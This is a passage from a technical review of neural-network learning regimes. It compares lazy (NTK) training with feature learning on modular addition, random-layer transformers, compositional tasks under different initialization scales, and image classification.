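Mallinar and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with AdamW at p = 61 and found circulant blocks in W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ contains the input weights. This matrix correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the square root of the network's AGOP. AGOP alignment rose from the start of training, but circulant deviation improved early only for multiplication and division and late for addition and subtraction, so the evidence against a lazy phase in networks is mixed. In separate runs with plain stochastic gradient descent, the networks reached full test accuracy only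 with a penalty, either on the weights (weight decay) or on the size of the AGOP.

### An ordinary kernel with transformed inputs

To check that the stripes caused the success, Mallinar and colleagues filled the first column of a matrix with random numbers, shifted it to produce the other columns, and used the matrix to transform the inputs. They then trained a model with a fixed, standard Gaussian kernel on the transformed inputs. It learned modular addition and multiplication, and did better than the RFM, which had to learn its features from the data.

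So a model with fixed features can generalize on modular addition after training on part of the table. The random numbers in the matrix carry no information about addition, but the shift from one column to the next encodes the cyclic order of the numbers being added. One-hot inputs don't encode this order, and an ordinary kernel cannot recover it. The researchers supplied it by hand, much as giving the relevant variable larger initial weights could make lazy training work in sparse regression. For this task, features have to change only if they don't already encode the cyclic order.

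The same transformation helped networks. Trained on 17.5% of the table, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks with one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000 passes.

### When the features learn only part of the rule

Changing the features does not guarantee that they will encode the whole rule. Tomàs and colleagues trained an RFM on 98% of the addition table modulo 61, leaving out only the 61 doubles, such as 4 + 4. It got every double wrong. When they also moved one random training pair to the test set, accuracy with a Gaussian kernel rose from 0% to 98%. With a quadratic kernel, accuracy reached 62% after they had moved 100 pairs and 91% after 200.

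The feature matrix shows what went wrong. The only notable stripe in its off-diagonal blocks was for b − a = 0, which makes 3 + 5 similar to 5 + 3. The RFM had learned that order doesn't matter, which is no use for working out 4 + 4. Moving each pair to the test set together with its mirror image did not help.

Symmetry explains why no other stripe appeared. The complete table looks the same after any shift of a or of b, once the answers are renamed to match, so nothing would make one difference stand out in an RFM trained on it. Without the doubles, the table still looks the same after shifting both numbers by the same amount or multiplying both by the same nonzero number. These operations can turn any nonzero difference into any other nonzero difference, so only the difference 0 can stand out. Random gaps in the training data break the symmetry and let a full set of stripes develop.

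Tomàs and colleagues also started an RFM from the matrix with the single stripe and trained it on half of the table modulo 29. It memorized the training pairs and predicted exactly those unseen pairs whose mirror images were in the training set. A starting kernel can therefore keep later feature learning from solving the task, even with training data that would be enough from a neutral start.

### Transformers with random middle layers

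Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention and MLP layers of two-layer transformers at their random initial values. They used gradient descent to train only the token embeddings, the positional embeddings (vectors that encode each token's position in the sequence) and the unembedding (the output layer that turns the last activations into scores). At width 1,024, the frozen layers contain about 25 million weights, and the trainable part for modular addition is less than 2% of that size.

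Besides modular addition, the tasks were retrieving the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and judging whether parentheses are balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
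| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

A fully trained LSTM (an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time) reached only 53% on ten-digit addition at width 1,024, so success depends on the transformer architecture as well as width.

Zhong and Andreas then froze some of the embeddings too. On modular addition at width 1,024, they found the following:

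| Trained parts | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding only | 47.9% | 0.4% |
| Token and positional embeddings only | 68.3% | 1.2% |
| Token embeddings and unembedding | 100% | 100% |

When only the unembedding is trained, the model is a linear combination of 1,024 fixed random features. It memorized almost half of the training pairs but was at chance on new ones. The symmetry of the random embeddings implies that so few features can remove only a few percent of the squared error on average. Zhong and Andreas did not test the whole model's initial NTK, which would also include the gradients for the embeddings, so this is a narrower test than lazy training of the whole model.

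The training set contained 95% of the addition table, so the test accuracy is less informative than it looks. For about 95% of the test pairs (a, b), the training set contains (b, a), so a model that had memorized the training pairs and learned only that order doesn't matter would get most of the test pairs right. The trained embeddings are better evidence that the model learned a rule, because they place the numbers in order around a circle, as in fully trained transformers.

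Training changes these embeddings substantially from their random initial values. For 199 random vectors of length 1,024, the ten directions with the most variation account for about 10% of the total variance. After training, the top ten directions at the embedding layer accounted for 73%. The frozen layers therefore receive very different inputs, so their activations change even though their weights do not. Like the RFM, the random transformer is not an example of lazy training.

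The two models also learn similar representations. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) notes that with one-hot inputs, a network's first weight matrix works as a learned embedding. The RFM's matrix M^(1/2) likewise gives each number a new list of coordinates. In the RFM, the similarity between a first operand and a second operand comes to depend on their modular difference, as does the similarity between any two numbers whose embeddings lie on a circle.

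### How random layers can add

Suppose the embedding places the number a at the point (cos ωa, sin ωa). A hidden unit with random weights r and s on these coordinates receives r·cos ωa + s·sin ωa, a wave in a with a random phase. Once attention has combined the two positions, the unit receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, as in Gromov's hand-built network. The activation function turns these into products of waves, which a trained unembedding can combine into the answer. On this account, the middle layers can keep their random weights because the learned embedding and unembedding make their generic products useful.

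Greater width may help by letting the unembedding separate more products of waves. With k frequencies, there are up to 4k waves, the cosines and sines for both numbers, and 4k(4k + 1)/2 possible products of two waves, or 10 for one frequency and 210 for five. Each product reaches the unembedding along its own random direction. In 1,024 dimensions, the unembedding can separate 210 directions and filter out the unneeded products, but in 16 dimensions the directions overlap. Using only one frequency would reduce the overlap but leave a tiny margin between right and wrong answers. Full training can avoid the overlap by adjusting the middle layers to compute mainly the useful products. Zhong and Andreas show that six dimensions are enough for modular addition with suitably chosen weights.

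This count is a plausible explanation of the failure at width 16. Nobody has tested it directly, but a related experiment by Zhong and Andreas supports it. They trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate the outputs of small target transformers, and the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. The random layers could imitate a computation only if it needed few dimensions compared with their width.

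Zhong and Andreas call this "subspace selection". Training produces input codes that keep the activations in a small subspace where the random layers happen to compute something useful. On modular addition, the ten leading directions accounted for 64% of the variance after the first layer and 45% after the second, compared with 22% and 14% in fully trained transformers. The ten individual units with the highest variance accounted for only about 3%, so the solution was not a small subnetwork among the random weights.

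Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, attribute subspace selection to a known problem of deep random networks, whose activations for different tokens become more alike with each layer. This can't be the whole explanation for modular addition, because the concentration is greatest in the embeddings, before any frozen layer has acted. It does explain why accuracy falls with depth. On ten-digit addition, random transformers fell from 100% accuracy with two layers to about 23% with eight or sixteen.

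Extra width does not necessarily make up for a lack of depth. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested frozen random transformers with six layers and a width of 5,376. They only partly learned copying and addition, and their training loss on a cellular automaton (a row of cells updated by a fixed local rule) stayed at the level of random guessing for 50,000 steps.

Zhong and Andreas's random transformers were clearly poor at storing arbitrary facts. To test this, the researchers assigned random values to 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained transformers of width 128 to memorize them. The fully trained model recalled 80.5% of the values and the random one recalled 4.5%. This amounts to 2.88 bits stored per trainable weight for the fully trained model and 0.41 for the random one. A wide lazy network has nearly the opposite problem on modular addition, where it memorizes but does not generalize.

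Modeling natural text requires both stored facts and rules. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 had about the same loss as a fully trained one of width 32, even though the random transformer had about 10 million trainable weights and the fully trained one had 0.7 million. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense together.

### Freezing one component at a time

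Dong and colleagues froze smaller parts of the transformer. In one version, they left the query and key weights at their random initial values. In another, they made attention a fixed random mixture of positions that did not depend on the input. They trained the embeddings and MLPs in both versions, and both learned addition modulo 599 with 100% accuracy from 40,000 pairs, about 11% of the table. Modular addition therefore does not require learned attention, since the two numbers always appear in the same positions.

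Retrieval is different because the position of the right value changes from one input to the next. The fixed mixture reached only 11% accuracy on this task, while the version with random queries and keys reached 97% because changes in the activations could still change where it attended.

Freezing part of a model can also slow learning without preventing it. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) studied modular addition in a transformer with four alternative MLPs and a router that picks one for each token. With a learned router, all five runs generalized, after a median of about 10,000 passes through the data. With a frozen random router, four of five runs generalized, after a median of about 27,500 passes, and the fifth was still at chance after 40,000.

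### Where the algorithm is

Zhong and Andreas interpret their results as evidence that some algorithms are already present in a transformer at initialization and that training only has to find the right codes. A good argument for this is that the embedding looks up each number separately and the unembedding only takes weighted sums, so any interaction between a and b must happen in the frozen layers.

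But this interaction can be very generic. If random products of waves are enough, the same frozen layers could work for addition modulo 97 or a scrambled addition table, given different embeddings. Nothing in them would be specific to 199 or to the order of the numbers. It seems that the random layers supply a multiplication that many algorithms can use, and the learned codes determine which algorithm the whole model carries out.

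*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that, with a suitable prompt, a transformer with entirely random weights can reproduce a kernel estimator. A kernel estimator predicts by averaging known answers, giving more weight to those whose inputs are more similar to the new one. Here too, the random layers provide a general-purpose operation, and the input determines what the model computes with it.

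It is also uncertain which version of the rotation algorithm the random transformer uses. Researchers distinguish a "Clock" version, which multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers, from a "Pizza" version, which first averages the two embeddings. Zhong and Andreas computed two metrics, both 0.88, and judged the solution to be Clock-like. The first metric is high when the correct answer's score doesn't depend on a − b, which favors Clock. But the second is high when the output responds in the same way to both embeddings, which favors Pizza because averaging them first would have that effect. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) treats both labels as claims about what these networks learn, not as established facts.

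On the retrieval task, Zhong and Andreas found that the random transformer has attention patterns like those of trained models. Each value attends to its marker, and the final query attends to the matching value. Yet the attention weights that produce these patterns are random. An interpretability researcher who inspected only those weights would find no trace of the task, and would have to run the model on real inputs to see the algorithm.

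## Combining two learned operations: initialization and the choice between rule and table

Some training sets are consistent with several general solutions, and the size of the initial weights can determine which one a network learns. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, built such a case. Each input is a sequence of nine tokens, most of them random numbers between 20 and 99. Somewhere in the sequence, two operation tokens follow a number x. The four possible operation tokens stand for +5, +1, −2 and −8. A transformer has to apply both operations to x and ignore the other numbers. It is never trained on an operation by itself.

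The table shows how much the answer differs from x for each pair.

| First token | then 1 (+5) | then 2 (+1) | then 3 (−2) | then 4 (−8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (+5) | +10 | +6 | +3 | −3 |
| 2 (+1) | +6 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 (−2) | +3 | −1 | −4 | −6 (the rule gives −10) |
| 4 (−8) | −3 | −7 | left out | −16 |

Fourteen of the 16 pairs follow the rule. Zhang and colleagues deliberately mislabeled (3,4) as x − 6 and left (4,3) out of training. If x is 50, composing the two operations for (4,3) gives 40, and copying the label of (3,4) gives 44.

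Both answers are reasonable. Order makes no difference in any other pair, so a table that treats mirrored pairs alike fits all 15 training pairs, while composition fits 14 and needs an exception for the other. Composition also requires more of the network, because no training example has an answer ten below its number.

### Initial weight size and depth

Zhang and colleagues drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer and γ is the initialization rate. A larger γ means smaller weights. With 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.17 at γ = 0.3, 0.05 at γ = 0.5 (a common default) and 0.008 at γ = 0.8.

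The experiments varied γ in transformers with two to six layers. With small initial weights, the models tended to answer x − 10 for the missing pair. With larger ones, they tended to answer x − 6, often with nearly 100% accuracy. With very large initial weights, deeper networks failed even on new sequences with pairs from the training set.

For each of three random seeds, they trained with nine learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.0003. They took each seed's highest accuracy for x − 10 and, separately, its highest for x − 6, then averaged each over the seeds. The diagram therefore shows which solutions a network can reach when the learning rate is tuned for each one, and these may differ from what it typically learns. Four runs per setting with GPT-2, a language-model architecture with several attention heads, gave the same trend over a narrower range of γ.

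### Why small weights might favor composition

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small weights has to build up its capacity during training, so it finds the solution that fits the data with the least capacity. Composition needs four single operations, and treating mirrored pairs alike needs ten mappings. If each operation or mapping were a table over the 80 possible numbers, composition would take 400 entries, including 80 for the exception, and the ten mappings would take 800. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has shown that gradient descent minimizes such a count.

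The attention patterns of two-layer networks match the two solutions. At γ = 0.5, the first layer gathers both operation tokens at the end of the sequence, and the second layer brings in the number. Mirrored pairs have nearly the same representation after the first layer, so the network gives them the same answer. At γ = 0.8, the first layer copies the number to each operation token, and the second layer combines the two results. Inputs with the same answer, such as 36 − 2 − 2 and 30 + 1 + 1, have nearly parallel vectors at γ = 0.8 but not at γ = 0.5.

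The γ = 0.8 network seems to combine each operation with the original number and then merge the results, rather than apply one operation after the other. This is enough for the task because shifts can be added in any order.

The number embeddings differ too. At γ = 0.8 they lie in numerical order, with steps of 3 and 4 along two directions. The differences between the four operations are all sums of 3s and 4s. At γ = 0.5 the embeddings show no clear order.

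Small weights also lead to condensation, in which the weight vectors of many units line up along a few shared directions. Zhang and colleagues found this in the first layer's query weights at γ = 0.8 but not at γ = 0.5, and they take it as a sign of lower complexity. However, the same learned change can look condensed in a network with small random weights and be hidden in one with large random weights. For example, if training adds the same vector, with entries of size 0.02, to every unit's weights, the cosine similarity between two units is about 0.85 when the random part has size 0.008, but only 0.14 when it has size 0.05.

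A better test of the explanation is whether exceptions to the rule slow training. A follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), changed the answers for up to six groups of mirrored pairs and averaged nine runs per setting. Networks took longer to fit the data with more exceptions at γ = 0.8, but the number of exceptions made little difference at γ = 0.5. When only (1,2) and (2,1) broke the rule, the small-weight network was also slow to learn (1,1) and (2,2), although their answers followed the rule. This is good evidence that the small-weight network shares each operation across pairs.

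### Weight decay, learning rate and training objective

In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers with different learning rates and weight decays, keeping γ at 0.5. Raising either setting, within limits, made the compositional answer more common without smaller initial weights. They left both (3,4) and (4,3) out of these runs because the mislabeled pair made training unstable at high learning rates.

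The 2025 follow-up used the same two missing pairs and no mislabeled one. Zhang and colleagues trained a ten-layer GPT-2 and saw this progression as they made the initial weights smaller:

- The network memorized training sequences and did poorly even on new sequences with pairs it had seen.
- It learned the seen pairs, but gave different answers to (3,4) and (4,3).
- It gave the same wrong answer to both missing pairs.
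- It composed the operations and got both missing pairs right.

More weight decay moved the networks in the same direction, on average over three runs. This dataset had no mislabeled pair, so such a pair can't be why networks with larger weights failed to compose.

The follow-up also tested an image generator that had seen four of eight combinations of size, color and shape. When asked for a small red circle, the generator drew a triangle if it had been trained from default initial weights and a circle if it had been trained from smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues also reported better results on several language tasks, but in many of these comparisons they reduced the initial weights and increased the weight decay together, so the effect of each change is unclear.

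To isolate the effect of weight decay, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, trained two transformers from identical initial weights at γ = 0.48, one without weight decay and one with a weight decay of 0.8. The weights condensed in the network with weight decay, which was also much more accurate on the two missing pairs. This is a single pair of runs, but the initial weights cannot explain the difference.

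Xu and colleagues also explain how weight decay can produce condensation in a two-layer ReLU network that starts out lazy. They prove that in a sufficiently wide network, the kernel changes by a negligible fraction while the network fits its data. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and the small remaining error is approximately

−λ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where λ is the weight decay, K the kernel matrix, I the identity matrix and y the list of correct answers. As weight decay shrinks the weights, K shrinks and the error grows. The error then turns the units toward a few directions. Their proof of this last stage assumes that the sizes of the units settle down.

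In their example, a network with 200 units learned a function from four points. The loss reached its minimum after 447 steps, the sizes of the units had nearly settled by step 16,000, and the units had formed tight groups by step 80,000. The test error also fell late, so the network grokked. As in sparse regression, weight decay let a network with large initial weights eventually reach the kind of solution that small initial weights tend to produce.

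The learning rate may matter for a related reason. At a learning rate of 0.00025, the peak in many of the 2024 runs, one Adam step is about 0.5% of a typical initial weight at γ = 0.5 and 3% at γ = 0.8. Smaller initial weights and a higher learning rate therefore both raise the effective learning rate, as weight decay did in the modular-addition transformers.

Even the choice of which tokens to predict can change the outcome. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (Lin, Zhang and Xu, 2025) used the version with the mislabeled pair and a common default initialization. GPT-2 tended toward the solution that did not follow the rule when it was trained to predict only the answer. When it was trained to predict every token in the sequence, as language models are, it switched to composition in three runs, and this tendency became stronger with depth. Most of the extra tokens are random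 and so unpredictable, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this noise acts as a regularizer.

### How the answers shape the embeddings

Counting mappings does not explain how gradient descent finds the smaller set. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, looked for an explanation in the first steps of training. They mixed two tasks in one dataset. Tokens 11 to 20 marked an addition task, where the network had to add their value to a number between 21 and 120. Tokens 1 to 10 marked a memory task, where each combination of a number and two tokens had its own randomly chosen answer.

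At γ = 0.3, a two-layer transformer learned addition and the random answers at about the same speed, and it did not generalize to two missing pairs of addition tokens. At γ = 0.8, it learned addition much faster than the random answers, and its loss on the missing pairs also fell.

To explain this, Yao and colleagues analyzed a simpler network that adds up the embeddings of its input tokens and passes the sum through one hidden layer. With tiny weights, its scores start close to zero, so it gives every possible answer the same probability. The embedding of a token then changes at the rate

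r·(P − u)·W.

Here r is the token's share of the data, P is the distribution of correct answers among inputs that contain the token, and u is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The matrix W comes from the later layers and is the same for every token. So at first, two tokens can have different embeddings only if they differ in r or P.

For the addition tokens, P shifts with the token's value. The average answer is about 97 for inputs with token 11 and 106 for inputs with token 20. Tokens with similar values therefore get similar embeddings, which soon line up in numerical order. For the memory tokens, P is the same in every case, so their embeddings stay nearly parallel, which makes them hard for the network to distinguish. Yao and colleagues derived a similar equation for a one-layer transformer, whose attention starts as a plain average over the tokens when the weights are small.

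In a modified version of the memory task, the range of the random answers depended on the tokens. The network learned this version much faster, although the task still had no rule. The "reasoning bias" in the paper's title is therefore, at least early in training, a bias toward tokens with distinctive answers, and addition happens to have such tokens.

The theory predicts no early advantage from small weights on modular addition, because P is the same for every number on the complete table. It also covers only the start of training, and it doesn't predict which answer a trained network will give to a missing pair.

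The same paper reports that a GPT-2 model trained on a mixture of logic puzzles and children's stories learned the puzzles faster. The average cosine similarity between token embeddings was 0.123 for the puzzles and 0.531 for the stories, in line with the theory. But γ was 0.8 throughout, so these results don't show that small weights caused the difference.

### Operations whose order matters

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) tested composition with operations whose order generally affects the result. Each of eight operation tokens stood for a random rearrangement of 16 symbols. Ali trained a two-layer transformer on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and tested it on the other 19.

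Weight decay again mattered. Without it, accuracy on the missing pairs was 13–17% at every initial weight size. (Random guessing among 16 symbols would give 6%, though Ali calls 13–17% chance.) With moderate weight decay, accuracy reached 90%. Too much lowered it again at most of the sizes tested.

The advantage of small initial weights did not replicate. Composition was most reliable when the weights started near the usual size of 1/√d. At 1.1 times that size, all 12 runs reached at least 84% accuracy. At half the usual size (γ = 0.67 for this width), only 8 of 12 runs exceeded 50%.

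The theory of Yao and colleagues suggests a possible reason. Any two rearrangements in a row send the 16 symbols to 16 different answers, so every operation token occurs equally often with each answer. A network that starts with small weights would then not separate these tokens early in training. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Ali's own explanation is that the speed of memorization does not depend on the initial weights, while the rule develops more slowly when they are small. But the supporting model has a serious flaw. The part meant to represent the rule multiplies a fixed vector for each symbol by a number that depends on the pair. Multiplying a vector by a number can only keep or reverse the ranking of its entries, so this part can give each symbol at most two different answers.

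The experiments also varied when weight decay was active. Applying it only from step 5,000 to step 10,000 of a 20,000-step run gave 93% accuracy, about as good as a weaker weight decay throughout. Applying it only during the first 5,000 steps gave 15%, but shifting that window 400 steps later raised accuracy to 93%. Ali concludes that the window must not start too early. However, the shift also moved the window's end from step 5,000 to step 5,400, so the network may instead need weight decay until slightly later in training.

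Ali found no weight-decay schedule that led a two-layer transformer to compose the command "jump" in SCAN, a dataset of simple written commands. Zhang and colleagues had reported better generalization on SCAN with small initial weights and strong weight decay, but they tested a different command, "turn left".

### Are networks with larger weights lazy?

Zhang and colleagues compare large initial weights to the lazy regime, but they did not measure the NTK. The attention patterns they report suggest that the network at γ = 0.5 is not strictly lazy. Its first layer picks the two operation tokens out of nine, while a lazy network's attention would stay close to its random starting pattern. Copying the mirrored pair therefore seems to rely on learned features too. If so, the network learns features at both settings, and raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 changes which ones.

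A strictly lazy network might also copy the mirrored pair, so x − 6 is weak evidence about the regime. An input with (4,3) contains the same tokens as one with (3,4), and a kernel that depends mainly on which tokens are present would assign them high similarity.

The answer x − 10 is much harder to get from fixed features. The random initial embeddings don't indicate which numbers are close together, and 40 is never the correct answer for 50 in the training data. A network that answers 40 anyway has very probably learned how the numbers are related. None of these papers tests this by running kernel regression with the initial NTK on the same training data.

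## Image classification: when fixed features do as well

For most of the tasks so far, researchers knew a short rule in advance. Nobody has written down such a rule for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, and there may be no compact algorithm to find. Image classification can therefore show whether feature learning still helps in such cases. Whether it does depends on the architecture, and some networks classify images better when their features stay fixed.

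### Convolutional networks pushed into the lazy regime

A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. Chizat and colleagues trained one, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10 and made it lazier by raising the output scale α from 1 to 10,000,000. As α grew, test accuracy dropped and then leveled off. They repeated the comparison with wider versions of VGG-11 and of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers.

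| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, α = 1 | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, α = 10,000,000 | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, α = 1 | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18, α = 10,000,000 | 55.0% | 56.7% |

These scores are from 2019 and are low by current standards, but gaps of 28 and 34 points are large. However, the lazy networks failed to fit even their training images, so the table gives little evidence of how well their features would generalize if the networks did fit those images.

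Chizat and colleagues traced the poor fit to the kernel's eigenvalues. With 500 images and ten outputs, the kernel for VGG-11 has 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest were about ten times as large as the next ones, and the rest kept falling. Gradient descent learns components with small eigenvalues slowly, so it had fitted only part of the data when training stopped. Images made of random pixels gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the architecture causes the problem rather than the photographs.

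Other fixed features did much better. Chizat and colleagues cite two methods that reached 82.3% and 84.2% on CIFAR-10, and a linearized convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. All three fell short of the ordinary networks in the table, but by much less than the lazy networks did.

### Fully connected networks

In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) avoided poor fit by training their fully connected networks until they classified every training image correctly by a set margin. They used 10,000 images per dataset and merged the classes at random into two groups. They multiplied the network's output by α/√N, where N is the width and 1/√N is the NTK scaling. They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude and varied the width separately.

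At every width, the boundary between the regimes lay at an α proportional to 1/√N. This is the value that turns the NTK scaling into the mean-field scaling of 1/N, as the theory predicts. Which side of the boundary had the lower test error depended on the network and the images:

| Architecture | Images | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | MNIST digits, handwritten letters, Fashion-MNIST (clothes), CIFAR-10 | lazy |
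| Fully connected, 9 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | lazy |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | MNIST, with each image reduced to ten numbers | feature learning, slightly |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | feature learning |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | unclear, with the best results at intermediate α |

Lazy training still did better on Fashion-MNIST when Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 networks, so random variation in the initial weights does not explain its advantage. They also ran kernel regression with the empirical NTK from the end of training and got essentially the same test error as the trained network. This suggests that, where lazy training did better, the learned features were worse for new images than the random features they replaced.

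Geiger and colleagues cite related work in which a convolutional network on MNIST did better with feature learning than with lazy training at every training-set size. The test error fell as n^(−1/2) with feature learning and as n^(−1/3) with lazy training, where n is the number of training images. Halving the error therefore took four times as many images with feature learning and eight times as many with lazy training.

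These tasks are somewhat artificial because the classes are grouped at random, and a group of unrelated kinds of clothing is not a natural category. But the strength of lazy fully connected networks is not limited to this setup. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, describe them as often competitive and say that a principled explanation is still missing.

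### How sparse features can hurt

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, propose an explanation based on condensation, in which units align with one another. Small initial weights or weight decay can produce it. A condensed network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, however wide, behaves like one whose number of units is at most proportional to the number of training examples. Each ReLU unit has a kink where its input crosses zero, and a sum of relatively few such units is less smooth than a sum of many units spread over all directions. The extra variation in the network's output adds error in regions where the correct output hardly changes.

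They estimated how fast the test error falls for inputs on a sphere in d dimensions. If the target is smooth enough, the error is proportional to n^(−β), with

β = 2 + 2/(d − 1) for lazy training and β = 1 + 3/(d − 1) for feature learning.

In two dimensions, both exponents are 4. In five dimensions, the exponent is 2.5 in the lazy regime and 1.75 in the feature-learning regime, so ten times as much data reduces the error by factors of about 316 and 56, respectively. The derivation is not rigorous, but it agreed with experiments in which the right answer was the same for every input.

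By the formula, lazy training improves faster only if the target has more than about d/2 + 1 derivatives, or nearly 400 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. For rougher targets, the two regimes improve at the same rate. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but the formula alone does not show that their labels are smooth enough.

Petrini and colleagues therefore measured smoothness on images directly. They deformed test images slightly, moving each pixel by about one position, and compared the resulting change in the network's output with the change caused by random noise of the same size. A small deformation leaves the object recognizable, so a good classifier's output should change little. On all three datasets they tested, fully connected networks were less sensitive to deformations in the lazy regime, where they also had lower test errors. This supports the explanation, but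 it doesn't prove that feature-learning networks made more errors because they were more sensitive to deformations.

The argument applies when the answer varies smoothly in many directions and the architecture needs many different units to represent that variation. When the answer depends on only a few directions, as in the hidden quadratic function, concentrating the units helps. Both effects can occur in the same network. On images, feature learning also made fully connected networks less sensitive to uninformative pixels at the edges, but the harm from concentrating the units apparently outweighed this benefit.

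The argument does not apply to modern convolutional networks. The best of them become less sensitive to deformations as they train, so feature learning has the opposite effect in these networks. Petrini and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

### Too much feature learning

Even convolutional networks can learn features too strongly. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, trained VGG and ResNet models on CIFAR-100 over a grid of output scales α and learning rates, counting only settings where training accuracy exceeded 99%. For every network, test accuracy was highest at an intermediate α. For one network, the best accuracy rose from 53.57% at α = 1 to 59.76% at α = 1/16, then fell at smaller values. On artificial dog images, choosing the right α helped more when the images varied in more ways.

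To explain this, Yeom and colleagues analyzed a two-layer ReLU network trained to separate two noisy clusters of points. When the initial weights are very small, the units turn toward the average training example of their class. With limited data, this average includes some noise, so units that follow it too closely point slightly away from the true center. When the initial weights are larger, the units fit more of the noise in individual examples. The best initial size balances the two errors, and in this model it goes to zero when data are plentiful, because the average is then accurate. The proof assumes that any two training examples are similar if they share a class and dissimilar if they don't, which is hardly true of real photographs. The experiments also didn't use data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which may change the best α.

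Fixed features also have an advantage when the task changes over time. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that when networks were trained on a series of tasks, those that learned features more strongly forgot more of the earlier tasks.

### The amount of change and its usefulness

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared the test error of trained networks with that of kernel regression using their NTKs. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet and its kernel had similar errors up to about 10,000 training images, a fifth of the full training set. But on "staircase" functions of 30 bits, a trained network's error was orders of magnitude smaller than its kernel's beyond about 1,000 examples. These functions are sums of parities, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term adds at least one new bit.

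How well the kernel matches the task explains most of this difference. The NTK of a convolutional network learns smooth functions first, and it learns patterns among nearby pixels more easily than patterns spread across the image. The labels of natural images depend largely on such local patterns, so much more of the target lies in the kernel's leading eigenfunctions than for the staircase functions. Feature learning therefore helps most when the initial kernel suits the task badly.

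Göring and colleagues also tested whether the amount of feature change predicts generalization. They trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones, which leave nothing to generalize. On CIFAR-10, the NTK changed by similar amounts in both cases, even by a measure that ignores the kernel's overall size. On staircase functions, the kernel seemed to change more with true labels when there was enough data. But this difference disappeared when they multiplied the output by 100, which had little effect on the test error.

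A measure that used the true target worked better. For the staircase functions, Göring and colleagues counted how many leading eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer's kernel they needed to approximate the target, and this number closely followed the test error. The direction of the change matters, then, and its size alone says little. (One can compute this measure only when the right answers are known, so it cannot replace a test set.)

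### Shortcuts among the leading eigenfunctions

A kernel can also be well aligned with the wrong rule. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one of its datasets, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the training set, a small patch appears in the corner of 95% of the images of 0–4 but only 5% of the images of 5–9. A network can therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly using only the patch.

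Lim and colleagues proved for linear networks that shortcuts can have large eigenvalues simply because they are common. Suppose the data form clusters whose centers lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, and the examples have variance v around their centers in every direction. If a cluster contains a share π of the examples, its direction has eigenvalue v + π. With v = 1, the eigenvalue is 1.95 for a cluster with 95% of the examples and 1.05 for one with 5%, so the network learns the common cluster's direction almost twice as fast.

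The imbalance remains after training. The final weight along each direction has size π/(v + π), which is 0.49 for the common cluster and 0.05 for the rare one. If the clusters are tight, with v = 0.01, the sizes are 0.99 and 0.83. The common direction therefore dominates the final output mainly when examples vary widely within each cluster.

This formula describes the linear predictor with the smallest average squared error, whether or not the kernel changed during training. Lazy networks thus have shallow biases of their own, but learning features does not remove this one from linear networks.

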